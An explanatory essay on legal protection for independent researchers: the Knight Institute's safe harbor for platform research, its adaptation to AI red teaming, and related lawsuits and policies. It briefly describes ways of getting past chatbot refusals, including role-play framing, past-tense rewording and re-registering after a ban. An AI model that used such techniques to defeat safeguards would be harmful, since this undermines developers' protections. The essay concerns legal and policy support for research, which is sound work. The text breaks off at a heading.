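# Alex Abdo and the Knight Institute on legal protection for independent researchers who study AI systems

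## What protection did Abdo and the Knight Institute first propose for researchers?

Alex Abdo directs litigation at the Knight First Amendment Institute, which Columbia University and the John S. and James L. Knight Foundation set up in 2016 to defend freedom of speech and the press in the digital age. Before that, he spent eight years at the American Civil Liberties Union. According to the Institute's biography, *Alex Abdo*, he argued the 2015 appeal there that ended the National Security Agency's call-records program. Some of his later work concerns legal threats by social media companies against people who study them.

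Since 2018 the Knight Institute has campaigned for a "safe harbor" for researchers, meaning a rule or promise that protects conduct from legal action as long as stated conditions are met. In 2022 Abdo and four co-authors published a draft statute that would create one, but it covered only research on platforms such as Facebook. Two years later a group of AI researchers, which did not include Abdo, adapted the idea to the testing of commercial AI models.

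### How outsiders study a platform

Each user of a social media platform sees a different feed, so a researcher learns little from looking at just one. In *A Safe Harbor for Platform Research*, a white paper the Knight First Amendment Institute published in January 2022, Abdo and his co-authors describe the methods outside researchers use instead. One is scraping, in which a program automatically visits many pages and copies their contents, such as the public posts of every candidate in an election. Another is data donation, in which volunteers let a tool record what the platform shows them. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran one such tool, a browser plug-in called Ad Observer. It copied the ads that consenting Facebook users saw, along with limited, anonymous information about how advertisers had targeted them. Researchers also create research accounts, which exist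 only to test how a service responds to a given kind of user. TheirTube, a Mozilla-funded project, used six accounts with different ideological leanings to see which videos YouTube would recommend to each.

Such work can show that a company has broken a promise. The news organization The Markup paid Facebook users to browse with a custom browser, and found that Facebook kept recommending political groups after promising to stop.

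All of these methods can violate a platform's terms of service, the contract a user accepts in order to use it. When the white paper came out, Facebook's terms prohibited collecting data automatically without the company's permission, creating accounts solely for research, and helping anyone else do either. The terms purported to apply even to people who had left the platform. A researcher who broke them could lose their account and be sued for breach of contract. Researchers also risked liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court left partly open whether that law applies to violations of terms of service.

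Data brokers, commercial rivals and intelligence services can use a scraper as easily as a sociologist can, and Abdo and his co-authors accept that platforms have good reasons for a general ban. They object to the lack of any exception.

### From a request to Facebook to a draft law

The Institute first asked Facebook to add a safe harbor to its own terms of service. In August 2018, it sent the company a letter on behalf of five journalists and researchers, including the reporter Kashmir Hill and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. According to the press statements in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research*, the letter asked Facebook to allow scraping of public information and temporary research accounts if the work served the public interest and respected users' privacy.

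Facebook conceded that its terms "sometimes get in the way of" such work but maintained that researchers could get their data through other channels. More than 200 researchers replied in an open letter in June 2019 that "this is mainly not true." Abdo said in MediaWell's interview *Two Questions on Fair Use* that the negotiations lasted 18 months. Facebook ultimately refused. According to the white paper, it did so on the grounds that it could not tell good-faith uses of these tools from bad-faith ones.

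In October 2020, about two weeks before the presidential election, Facebook sent Edelson and McCoy a cease-and-desist letter. The company told them to stop using Ad Observer and take down the results of their earlier research, and threatened further action if they did not comply by November 30. The Institute and lawyers from the firm Ballard Spahr represented the two researchers, who declined to disable the plug-in. Months of negotiation followed.

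On August 3, 2021, Facebook suspended their accounts, a few hours after Edelson told the company that they were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the Capitol. The suspensions also cut off their access to two Facebook data tools, the Ad Library interface and CrowdTangle, and Edelson said that more than two dozen other researchers and journalists had relied on the project for data. This account comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute, which was counsel for one side, and the timing does not prove a motive. Facebook publicly justified the suspensions by citing its consent decree, a binding privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Within two days, an FTC official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the decree did not require Facebook to shut the research down. Abdo responded by renewing the 2018 request that Facebook "formally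 establish an exception to its terms of service" for research that protected privacy and served the public.

By the time the white paper appeared, the Institute had turned to legislation. Abdo told MediaWell that if Facebook would not agree to the change, "maybe Congress or some other legislature should just mandate it." He wrote the paper with Andrew Keane Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, and three Institute colleagues, Ramya Krishnan, Stephanie Krent and Evan Welber Falcón.

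### The conditions of the draft Act

The Knight First Amendment Institute attached a draft "Safe Harbor for Social Media Research Act" to the paper. Its central clause protects "any person" from civil claims and criminal liability for collecting covered information in a newsgathering or research project on a platform, as long as the project meets the draft's conditions. The draft defines a platform as any digital service, regardless of size, through which two or more users interact publicly over the internet.

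The first condition is that the researcher use a "covered method of digital investigation", which the FTC would define but which must include automated collection, data donation and research accounts. The information must also be of a covered kind. This includes publicly available information, even if a reader has to log in to see it, and information about ads, including the advertiser's name and whatever the platform tells users about targeting. The FTC could add other categories if it found that collecting them would not unduly burden privacy. A volunteer's consent therefore would not extend the protection to everything on the volunteer's screen. A friend's private message, for example, is neither public nor an ad, so it would not be covered unless the FTC added a category that included it.

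The project's purpose must be to inform the general public about matters of public concern, and the researcher may not use the information for anything else. The limit on use matters more than the purpose requirement, since anyone can claim a public purpose at the start. A research project that becomes a commercial product loses its protection.

The researcher must take "reasonable measures" to protect the privacy of the platform's users. The FTC would define these measures, and its rules would have to cover theft and accidental disclosure of the data. They would also have to cover publishing anything that would readily identify a user without consent, except for public officials and public figures. Anyone who runs research accounts must also take reasonable measures to avoid misleading other users.

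A separate clause bars the researcher from providing the information to a government entity, using it to facilitate government surveillance, or using it to provide a government entity with any other service. Abdo and his co-authors mention only surveillance when they describe this clause, but its text is much broader. Read literally, it would strip protection from a researcher who found discriminatory housing ads and gave the data to a housing regulator.

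Last, the project must not "materially burden the technical operation of the platform", a phrase the FTC would also define. The agency would have 180 days to issue its rules and could amend them later. The proposal leaves so much to the agency because platforms differ in design and keep changing, so a statutory definition of "publicly available" would soon fit them badly. The FTC would also collect yearly reports from platforms with more than 100 million monthly users on whether the privacy and anti-deception measures were working.

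The draft protects projects regardless of who carries them out, and it requires no credentials. Abdo and his co-authors point out that people without formal standing do much of the useful work and that "journalist" is notoriously hard to define. They add that letting a platform or the government decide who qualifies would undermine the whole scheme, and that a narrow definition might conflict with the First Amendment.

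Under the draft, the courts decide whether a project qualifies. Researchers first assess their own projects, and if a platform sues, they must show the court that they met the conditions.

Under the draft, platforms could still limit how fast a visitor loads pages, use puzzles to block automated programs, and add new barriers whenever they like. The draft would protect a compliant researcher who gets past such a barrier, but it would not require any company to remove one. Abdo and the Knight Institute expect many researchers to be able to collect data despite these barriers, because they collect on a smaller scale than commercial scrapers do.

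### What the senators kept and what they dropped

Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar had already taken up the text when the white paper came out. They published a discussion draft of their Platform Accountability and Transparency Act in December 2021. The safe harbor was one section of the bill, which would also require platforms to disclose data. Abdo told MediaWell that the bill incorporated the Institute's language "almost verbatim". The version that the senators formally introduced a year later, the U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2022), largely matches his description. It has the same central clause as the Institute's proposal, the same limits on purpose and use, and the same rules on research accounts and technical burden.

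The missing condition is the bar on supplying data to government. The white paper notes its omission from the discussion draft, and the 2022 bill still lacks it. The limit on use partly serves the same purpose, since helping the police watch someone is hardly informing the public. The section-by-section summary from the Office of Senator Chris Coons gives no reason for omitting the express prohibition. The omission is odder because the same bill bars government entities from seeking data that approved researchers would receive from platforms through its other channel.

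The 2022 bill also tightened the privacy terms. Donors would have to give explicit consent, and the FTC's rules would have to discourage collecting and keeping non-public information that identifies users who haven't consented. The Institute's text had concentrated on security, use and publication. The bill covered only platforms with at least 50 million monthly users in the United States, so it would not have protected researchers studying smaller services.

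The bill did not pass in that Congress. In 2025 Coons tried to add a rewritten safe harbor to a child-protection bill in the U.S. Senate through an amendment. Under this version, no government agency could compel a protected researcher to hand over information about an individual for an investigation of that individual. Coons and Senator Bill Cassidy reintroduced the larger bill that December, and the Institute endorsed it, as it had the earlier version.

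### Good faith, bad faith and Cambridge Analytica

Facebook's reason for refusing had some merit. A scraper leaves much the same traces on a server whether a professor or a spammer runs it, so a company that promised not to sue the professor would have to tell the two apart. Abdo and his co-authors reply that the law already draws such distinctions. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US medical privacy law, lets researchers use very sensitive patient records, usually with consent but sometimes without it. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has an exemption for scientific and historical research.

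These comparisons show that a legislature can separate research from abuse without giving up on privacy, but they are weaker support for this particular draft because they rely on checks in advance. American researchers who want identifiable medical records without the patients' consent must generally get approval from an ethics or privacy board first. The European Digital Services Act, which the paper also cites, opens platform data to "vetted" researchers. The Institute deliberately left such a check out of its draft, for the free speech reasons given above, so good faith is judged only after someone has the data. The draft does spare Facebook from having to make a binding judgment, since the company may keep blocking whatever looks suspicious and a court decides any lawsuit.

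*Should journalists and researchers get a special exemption from Facebook's rules?* (2018), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, raised the privacy objection the same day the Institute announced its letter. It noted that fake accounts and automated harvesting were "the exact same things" that had caused Facebook's recent scandals. One scandal involved the Internet Research Agency, a Russian troll farm. The other involved Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users. An academic had gathered the data through a personality quiz, which also collected data about the quiz-takers' friends.

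The parallel is loose, because the quiz took its data through an interface that Facebook had opened to app developers, not by scraping or through fake accounts. Of the methods the draft covers, it most resembles data donation. The draft would not have protected the quiz, since the friends' private profile data were not covered information and selling political targeting is not informing the public. Still, the case exposes a gap in the Institute's draft. Its only sanction is the loss of immunity, which comes too late for people whose data have already leaked, whereas the senators' separate channel for approved researchers provides for civil and criminal enforcement against those who misuse the data they receive. Abdo himself told MediaWell that even public data can be very sensitive once someone aggregates and analyzes it.

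Abdo had a good answer to the privacy objection: outsiders had uncovered many of the platforms' own privacy abuses. Journalists at Gizmodo built a tool that kept its data on users' own computers, and used it to learn that Facebook was recommending sex workers to their clients as friends, although the workers had carefully kept their two identities separate. Facebook sent Gizmodo a cease-and-desist letter. Academic researchers found that Facebook was targeting ads with phone numbers that people had supplied only to secure their accounts. These cases make a strong argument for some exception, because a ban without any protects users from strangers but also makes the platform's own abuses harder to discover.

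### Acting before any court has ruled

A researcher relying on the draft would have to decide alone, before starting, whether a project qualified. Until the FTC issued its rules, the researcher would not know exactly what "reasonable measures" meant or how much traffic counted as a material burden. "Matters of public concern" would stay undefined even then, because it is not on the list of terms for the FTC to define. Some conditions also depend on later events, so a colleague who reused the data for a consulting job two years later could put the protection of the original collection in doubt.

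Researchers who meet the safe harbor's conditions could still be challenged, because it is a defense that they must prove. Abdo and his co-authors expect platforms to challenge some projects informally before considering a lawsuit, and expect researchers to justify their work to the company to avoid one. That is a fair prediction, but it gives some leverage back to the platform. By Abdo's own account, the researchers who most need protection lack the money or institutional backing to fight a legal threat, and a defense they may have to prove in court helps them least. A clear statute would at least make an empty legal threat easier to answer. Coons's 2025 amendment in the U.S. Senate went somewhat further by writing most of the definitions into the law itself and by providing that collecting data within its conditions is not, on its own, unauthorized access to a computer.

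None of these texts would have prevented Facebook from suspending Edelson and McCoy's accounts. The draft would have given them a solid reply to the 2020 cease-and-desist letter, because it clearly covers ads that consenting users donate. But the suspension in 2021 stopped much of their work, and Facebook didn't need a court to impose it. The summary of the discussion draft from Senator Chris Coons's office states explicitly that platforms could still take technical measures against scraping, "such as shutting down accounts".

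## What legal risks does a researcher run by probing a commercial AI system?

An AI company can close the accounts of anyone who tests its models, as Facebook did when it cut off the Ad Observer team by closing two accounts. Researchers who try to make a chatbot misbehave in order to find its flaws, a practice called red teaming, usually break the contract they accepted when they signed up, which can expose them to legal action. Depending on their methods, the company may also accuse them of hacking or of breaking a digital lock on copyrighted work. In 2025, the US government began to bar people from the country over their work on online platforms, which is a further concern for researchers who are not US citizens.

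### Breach of contract

The company's most obvious claim is that the researcher broke its terms of service. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five prohibit "platform abuse", a category that often includes bypassing a model's guardrails (the measures meant to prevent harmful output) or evading a ban. The paper concludes that research on breaking guardrails "would be prohibited despite its importance".

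Other clauses restrict particular subjects. OpenAI forbids national security and intelligence uses without its review and approval, but the researchers found no direct link for requesting a review. Anthropic forbids most systems that infer people's emotions. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek all restrict impersonating humans, which complicates psychology experiments in which participants must not know they are talking to a chatbot. These clauses mostly affect scholars who use a model to study people, while the ban on platform abuse matters more to those who study the model itself.

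Davidson and colleagues worked only from the documents and did not interview researchers, so they can show what a company could object to but not whether it does. The right document was sometimes hard to find. Google, for example, has separate terms for its Gemini programming interface, for its programming interfaces in general and for prohibited uses of generative AI. The study proposes a standard "Research Use" addendum that would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

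If a dispute did arise, the company would usually have chosen where it would be heard. Newman and Sawicki (2026), in *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, examined 86 generative AI tools and found that all of them had terms. Of these tools, 51 percent require arbitration, a private substitute for court, compared with 66 percent in an earlier study of online terms in other industries. A substantial majority require users to bring disputes where the provider is based, and most providers can change the terms at any time.

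Newman and Sawicki studied clauses on copyright and disputes rather than bans on research, but researchers who test a tool accept those clauses too. Users commonly promise not to infringe anyone's copyright with the tool, and nearly all the contracts let the provider demand compensation from a user who breaks such a promise, even unwittingly. A researcher who gets a model to reproduce a newspaper article, to show that it can, might therefore face a dispute over that clause as well. A researcher who wins in arbitration will usually set no precedent for others.

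Many of these restrictions may be unenforceable. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, argue that AI companies are trying to control material they do not own. They accept that most US courts will treat terms of service as a contract, at least if the user had reasonable notice of them. A user who clicked "I agree" has the weakest defense. Someone who used a chatbot without logging in has a better one, since a federal court in 2024 rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, which had scraped public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in.

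Their main argument is preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract claims arise under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, sometimes even when copyright does not protect the material. AI companies probably hold no copyright in what their models produce, so a term that controls the copying of that output, such as a ban on using it to train a rival model, may be unenforceable. Courts disagree about how often copyright law overrides contract claims. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a similar claim by the lyrics website Genius against Google in 2022, while other courts follow a 1996 decision that leaves most contract claims intact.

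The argument helps red-teamers less than the article's title suggests, because it works best against terms that suppress competition. Henderson and Lemley think "responsible use" terms, such as a ban on creating malicious code, are more likely to hold up in court because they protect public safety and not just control over copying. A company would surely argue that its ban on defeating guardrails also protects public safety.

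Henderson and Lemley also give practical reasons to worry less about a contract claim. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so a colleague who analyzes someone else's transcripts has usually broken no promise to the company. Damages would be hard to prove. Winning could also hurt AI companies, because they trained their models on other people's websites, sometimes in apparent breach of those sites' terms, and a victory could strengthen the claims against them. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no model developer that had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms, and the companies had only suspended accounts.

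In the white paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Abdo and his co-authors saw "compelling arguments" against enforcing platform terms that conflict with public policy, but thought that hardly any researchers could risk making them in court. Much of the harm is therefore in studies that nobody starts. The same is true of AI, since the problem is the cost of a lawsuit regardless of the service being studied, although they did not extend their point to AI.

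### Is it hacking to get past a refusal?

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) carries heavier consequences, because companies can sue under it and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. It covers anyone who obtains information by accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". For years, many courts took the second phrase to include using a computer for a purpose its owner had forbidden, so breaching a website's terms could be a federal crime.

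The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the case of a Georgia police sergeant who took money to look up a license plate in a database he was entitled to use. Under the Court's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person violates the law by entering an area of a computer, such as a file, folder or database, that is off-limits to them (gate down), but not by entering an area they are entitled to use (gate up) for an improper purpose.

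In footnote 8, the Court declined to decide whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether limits "contained in contracts or policies" count too. Abdo and his co-authors point out that a company could exploit that gap by rewriting its terms. "Do not collect data automatically" restricts what a visitor may do, but "you may not enter if you collect data automatically" looks more like a gate.

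Henderson and Lemley are more confident. They think *Van Buren* made it impossible to bring a CFAA claim against a user of a public website merely for breaching its terms. The decision gives their view some support, as does a 2022 appeals court ruling on scraping public LinkedIn profiles. But the Supreme Court expressly left the question open, so a cautious university lawyer won't treat it as settled.

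A language model fits the test badly because its knowledge is not stored in separate folders. Some legal scholars have suggested that training a model to refuse certain requests might create a gate, so that a tester who gets the answer anyway has entered a forbidden part of the model. Henderson and Lemley consider this "a stretch". They imagine a model that refuses to write a password-cracking tool but complies when the user tells it to act as a cybersecurity teacher and give the class an example of a forbidden tool. The user has only asked a question that the developer did not want the model to answer, without stealing a password or bypassing a restriction in the code.

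The two scholars' view is the better one, though it is their opinion and not a court ruling. Refusals are very easy to get past. Researchers have done it by putting a request in the past tense, and ordinary users can do it by accident. If the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, the user already has the whole model and there is nothing left to break into.

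Some testing methods are legally riskier than rewording a prompt. One is opening a new account under another name after a ban, which is much closer to bypassing a barrier to access. In the white paper, Abdo and his co-authors left open whether a user who continues after a platform has expressly revoked permission violates the CFAA. They also treated rate limits and CAPTCHAs as unresolved cases, because these control how people enter rather than whether they may. Red-teamers who send thousands of automated prompts could run into both.

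In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act over good-faith security research. That lowers the criminal risk, but a study of whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women may not count as security research, and the policy does not stop a company from suing.

A company can also accuse someone of hacking without suing them for it. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and gave examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. Two months later, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". It said that the Times had exploited a bug by using deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of service. A lawyer for the Times replied that it had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying. OpenAI made the accusation in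 a motion to dismiss parts of the copyright suit, not in a CFAA claim, so the court did not have to decide whether this was hacking. But OpenAI was describing what red-teamers do, which is to prompt a public chatbot repeatedly until it does something it should not.

The best-known recent lawsuit against a research group also left the central question open. In 2023, X Corp., which owns the platform formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech there. X accused it of scraping posts in breach of contract and of violating the CFAA. Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the case in March 2024, and X appealed. X had sought tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising, but Breyer held that it could not use a contract claim to recover losses caused by the group's published criticism. The CFAA claim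 failed because X had not adequately alleged the technological loss the statute requires.

An AI company that loses customers after an unfavorable evaluation would face the same difficulty under Breyer's reasoning. A company that could show damage to its systems would have a stronger case. It might also sue for trespass to chattels, a claim for interfering with someone's property, which in California requires harm to the computer itself. Henderson and Lemley doubt that such claims would usually succeed, but they note that a court let X proceed with one in November 2024, after the company alleged that scraping had caused server failures.

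### Section 1201 and the exemption that researchers did not get

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. Copyright owners can sue violators, but prosecutors can charge only those who act willfully and for commercial or financial gain, which academic researchers would rarely do. The worry for AI testers was that a guardrail might count as a lock, either on the model's software or on copyrighted text that the model had memorized.

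Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in October 2024, supporters asked for an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI, including its biases. Academic researchers, the Justice Department's computer crime section and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration backed the idea, while groups representing copyright owners opposed it.

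The Register recommended against the exemption. According to Henderson and Lemley, the Copyright Office took the position that researchers did not need one, because neither bypassing guardrails nor fine-tuning a model (training it further) in a way that avoids them is circumvention under Section 1201. Henderson and Lemley agree, and add that AI companies have a strong reason not to argue otherwise. To claim that a guardrail protects copyrighted works inside the model, a company would have to admit that the model stores them, which many authors and publishers suing AI companies want to prove.

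The researchers did not get the exemption, but they got a helpful interpretation of the law from the Copyright Office. The interpretation gives them less protection than an exemption would, because a court could disagree with it. Neither would protect them from contract claims or account closures. The next round is due in 2027. Since there is no AI exemption to renew, supporters would have to file a new petition and make their case again.

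### Pressure from the government

By 2023, some members of Congress had begun to treat research on disinformation as a form of censorship. A House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university program that studied disinformation. The program lost its funding and leadership and wound down under pressure from that inquiry, broad document demands and private lawsuits, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio* (2026).

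In December 2023, Abdo testified before a different House subcommittee, on homeland security. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, he said that researchers who study social media platforms and share their findings with the public, the companies and the government are exercising their First Amendment rights, and he urged the subcommittee to proceed carefully. This argument protects researchers from the state, but the First Amendment does not bind private companies, so it gives nobody a right to an account with OpenAI.

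The Institute made a similar argument in court on March 9, 2026, when it and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on behalf of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a membership group of about 500 people and organizations in 47 countries. The Coalition grew out of the Ad Observer dispute. The Institute's *Technology Researchers Challenge Trump Policy Threatening Deportation for Work on Social Media* lists Abdo as one of the lawyers.

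The suit challenges a visa policy that Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in May 2025. It allows the State Department to refuse visas to foreigners "responsible for, or complicit in," the censorship of Americans. Most examples in the original memo involved actions by foreign governments, such as threats to arrest people for what they post on American platforms. In December 2025, consular officers reportedly received instructions by cable to search applicants' work histories for fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, and trust and safety (protecting users from abuse). The instructions were to seek a finding of ineligibility for applicants who had done such work.

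Later that month, Rubio barred five people from the country. One was Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. The other four worked for nonprofits, including Imran Ahmed, the head of the group that X had sued. Ahmed was a permanent U.S. resident, and Rubio also found him deportable. Another court temporarily blocked his detention. The department's public reasons for the five actions included a report on hate speech and a petition for researchers' access to platform data.

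Two of the five lead organizations belong to the Coalition. Its other members mostly fear what might happen to them, but that fear has had documented effects. Noncitizen members refused to put their names on the Coalition's report, and some asked to be removed from its website. The Coalition suspended its events in the United States. It also spent tens of thousands of dollars to split its annual summit into two gatherings, one of them abroad, so that members would not have to cross a border.

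On July 14, 2026, Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues. The government's lawyer had told him that people with no connection to a foreign government's censorship had nothing to fear. Boasberg replied that the government had not shown a connection between such censorship and any of the private researchers and nonprofit leaders it had targeted. He found that the policy probably violates the First Amendment because it punishes only the side of the debate that favors more moderation. He did not rule on any individual's visa or deportation, and he declined to issue a separate order against retaliation because it was too broad on the evidence so far. On November 4, the court granted a request, which the government opposed, to clarify that the stay also covers a provision called "paragraph 8", according to the docket in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Coalition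 for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*.

The policy is aimed at work on platforms and online safety, and the government did not cite AI testing as a reason for any of the five December actions. In describing content moderation, Boasberg mentions AI only as something a warning label might disclose. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research (2026) defines its field more broadly and says the affected researchers help the public understand "social media and AI's impact on children", among other subjects. AI companies also employ compliance and trust-and-safety staff, so the wording of the December cable could cover noncitizens who test models for a living, though this is still a fear with no documented case.

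## How was the safe harbor adapted to AI, and what has come of it?

Two years after the white paper, a group of AI researchers took its central idea to companies instead of Congress. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked AI developers to make two promises to people who test released systems in good faith. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not take legal action over the research. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not suspend or block the researchers' accounts. The 2022 draft had no equivalent of the technical safe harbor.

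The paper has 23 authors, led by Shayne Longpre, then a doctoral student at MIT. The others include Peter Henderson and Arvind Narayanan, who was a visiting researcher at the Knight Institute in 2022 and 2023.

The authors repeatedly cite Abdo's white paper and call their legal safe harbor similar to its proposal. Longpre told VentureBeat that the Institute had proposed the idea first, for social media, and that his group "tried to learn as much as we could from this past effort". In March 2024 the group released an open letter making the same case, and the Knight Institute published a summary by eight of the authors the same day. The summary gives the researchers' views, so it is not evidence of Abdo's views on AI.

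According to the reporter Lucas Mearian, the letter went to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Midjourney, and had more than 150 signatures at its launch. Mearian names only a few signatories, and Abdo is not among them, so it is unclear whether Abdo signed.

### Why accounts matter more for AI

Outsiders have less to study in a chatbot than in a social network. The leading models require an account, and users cannot see one another's answers, so a company that closes a researcher's account also stops the researcher from observing the system.

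Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, with the most by Midjourney, which makes an image generator. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but one co-author, the artist Reid Southen, spoke openly. He had found that simple prompts could make Midjourney produce near-copies of copyrighted images. Southen told VentureBeat that the company responded by banning him three times, the first time within eight hours, and that this cost him nearly $300.

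The evidence that fear of such penalties deters other research is weaker. It comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who described waiting for someone else to go first, choosing tamer subjects and showing results only to close contacts. The authors admit their sample is skewed because it leaves out people who gave up before starting. They also write that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Their paper shows that companies suspended people for this kind of work, but not how often.

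### What each side would promise

The legal safe harbor takes its form from computer security. Many software companies publish a vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out how outsiders may look for and report flaws. Some promise not to sue anyone who follows the policy.

In the model text that Longpre and colleagues drafted, an AI company makes the same promise to good-faith researchers. It treats their work as authorized under the anti-hacking law and gives up any claim that they broke a digital lock. It also waives, for that work only, any terms of service that would forbid it. If someone else sues the researchers, the company will make it known that they acted in good faith. The open letter used the word "indemnify" for this protection, according to DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). That word usually means covering someone's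 losses, which the model text does not require the company to do.

In return, researchers may test only the systems the policy lists. They must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would be illegal. They may not violate anyone's privacy, disrupt the service or destroy data. If a flaw exposes other people's data, they must stop testing, report it at once and delete their copies.

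The company safe harbors that existed in 2024 mostly covered conventional security problems, such as unauthorized access to someone else's account. The proposed safe harbor would cover any flaw in a model's behavior, including output the usage policy forbids. For example, a researcher could make a chatbot produce hate speech to demonstrate the flaw.

Under the technical safe harbor, a company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalize the accounts of researchers who follow the same rules. It could not restrict a study merely because the results might hurt the company. It would also offer a research access program with independent review, hear appeals against suspensions, and reinstate researchers it had wrongly penalized.

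Researchers are hard to tell from malicious users, who may type the same prompts. One solution is to check people in advance. A company could let universities or nonprofits decide who gets access, and each organization would be responsible for any misuse under its own access keys. Meta had already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for its social media data. The other solution is to review suspensions afterward.

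The paper's appendix combines the two. Researchers register before they start, giving their names, affiliations, access keys, timeline and the forbidden topics they plan to test. If the company's systems later flag an account, staff look for a matching registration and can suspend the account if there isn't one. If there is, they check whether the account belongs to a recognized research institution, whether the violations fit the stated plan, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules. A company that still has concerns can suspend the account and explain why to the researcher's institution. The researcher can then appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who decides within about 30 days.

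### What companies offered in early 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers. None offered a full legal safe harbor for research beyond security, and only three had a visible way to appeal a penalty.

| Company | Protection for outside research | Appeal against account penalties |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research, "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" | Yes |
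| Anthropic | Security research only, with good faith at the company's sole discretion | None found |
| Meta | Security and privacy flaws only, with good faith at the company's sole discretion | None found |
| Cohere | Permission for adversarial testing if testers report violations immediately, but no explicit legal promise | None found |
| Google | Security research at most | None found |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
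| Midjourney | None | Yes |

The entry for Google is uncertain because Google has a safe harbor for security research according to the paper's text, but not according to its table.

OpenAI's entry would have been narrower before late January 2024, when the company added the two phrases about model research after reading a draft of the paper. This is the clearest sign that the proposal changed a company's behavior. Kapoor told VentureBeat that the change suggested companies "might actually be willing to go some of the way with us", though at that point none had firmly committed to the full proposal. The authors found the new wording ambiguous. They had also emailed OpenAI to ask what its usage policy exempted for research, and got no reply.

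### From a statute to a promise

Like the Institute's 2018 request to Facebook, the AI proposal relies on companies to bind themselves. The 2022 draft law would have blocked civil claims and criminal charges over covered research, whoever brought them. An AI company can give up only its own claims, so it cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or a photographer from suing over a picture the model has copied. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their legal safe harbor would not cover criminal liability, which matters most for image generators because some images are illegal to produce for any purpose. They suggest that governments protect such testing separately.

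The two designs also differ in who sets the conditions. Under the 2022 draft, the Federal Trade Commission would define the main terms and a court would apply them. In the AI version, researchers must comply with the company's own disclosure policy. The authors limit the company's power somewhat by insisting that it not be the sole judge of good faith, and they expect researchers to be able to justify their conduct in court. But a company could still allow testing of only a few systems or require a long confidentiality period.

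The 2022 draft did not restrict any technical barriers, including account closure. The AI proposal would protect accounts, but this requires someone to judge researchers while they are still working, and checking credentials is a convenient way to do that. Abdo and his co-authors had deliberately avoided relying on credentials. Longpre and colleagues cite that choice with approval. But the first test in their appendix is whether the account belongs to a recognized academic or research institution, and Southen, an independent artist, might well have failed it.

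The Knight Institute's draft would not protect researchers who study an ordinary chatbot, because it covers only services on which users interact publicly with one another. Someone who asks ChatGPT about apartments is having a private exchange with a program. The draft might cover a chatbot that replies in public threads on a social network, since the network is a platform and the replies are public posts, but most AI testing does not take place in public threads.

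### One housing study under both designs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot's housing advice varies with the user's race. She opens six research accounts, gives each an invented history that suggests a particular race, and uses each to ask the chatbot where to rent on the same budget. She then wants to share the results with a government evaluator.

Under the 2022 draft she has no protection, because the chatbot is not a platform. If Congress widened the definition of a platform, her research accounts would be a covered method, and she would not break the rule against misleading other users because she would not meet any. The chatbot's answers are neither public nor ads, so the FTC would have to add them as a new category of covered information. Giving her data to the evaluator would then break the ban on providing it to a government entity. The senators dropped that ban,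 but they kept the rule that researchers may use the data only to inform the public, so a private handover would still be risky. She would be safer publishing the results and letting the evaluator read them. The company could close all six accounts at any point.

The 2024 proposal protects the researcher only if the company has adopted it. Under its terms, biased advice counts as a flaw in the system's behavior, and the company waives any term against multiple accounts for her study. She must report what she finds and keep the details confidential for the agreed period. The model text does not bar the government from receiving her results, but she would probably have to wait about 90 days unless the company agreed to let her share them sooner.

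Registration creates another problem for her, because to protect the six accounts she would have to tell the company which ones they are. The company could then treat them differently from real customers' accounts, and she wants to measure how it treats real customers. An independent body could hold the list and reveal it only after a suspension, but in the appendix's sketch the company checks the registrations itself.

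### Where the promises could fail

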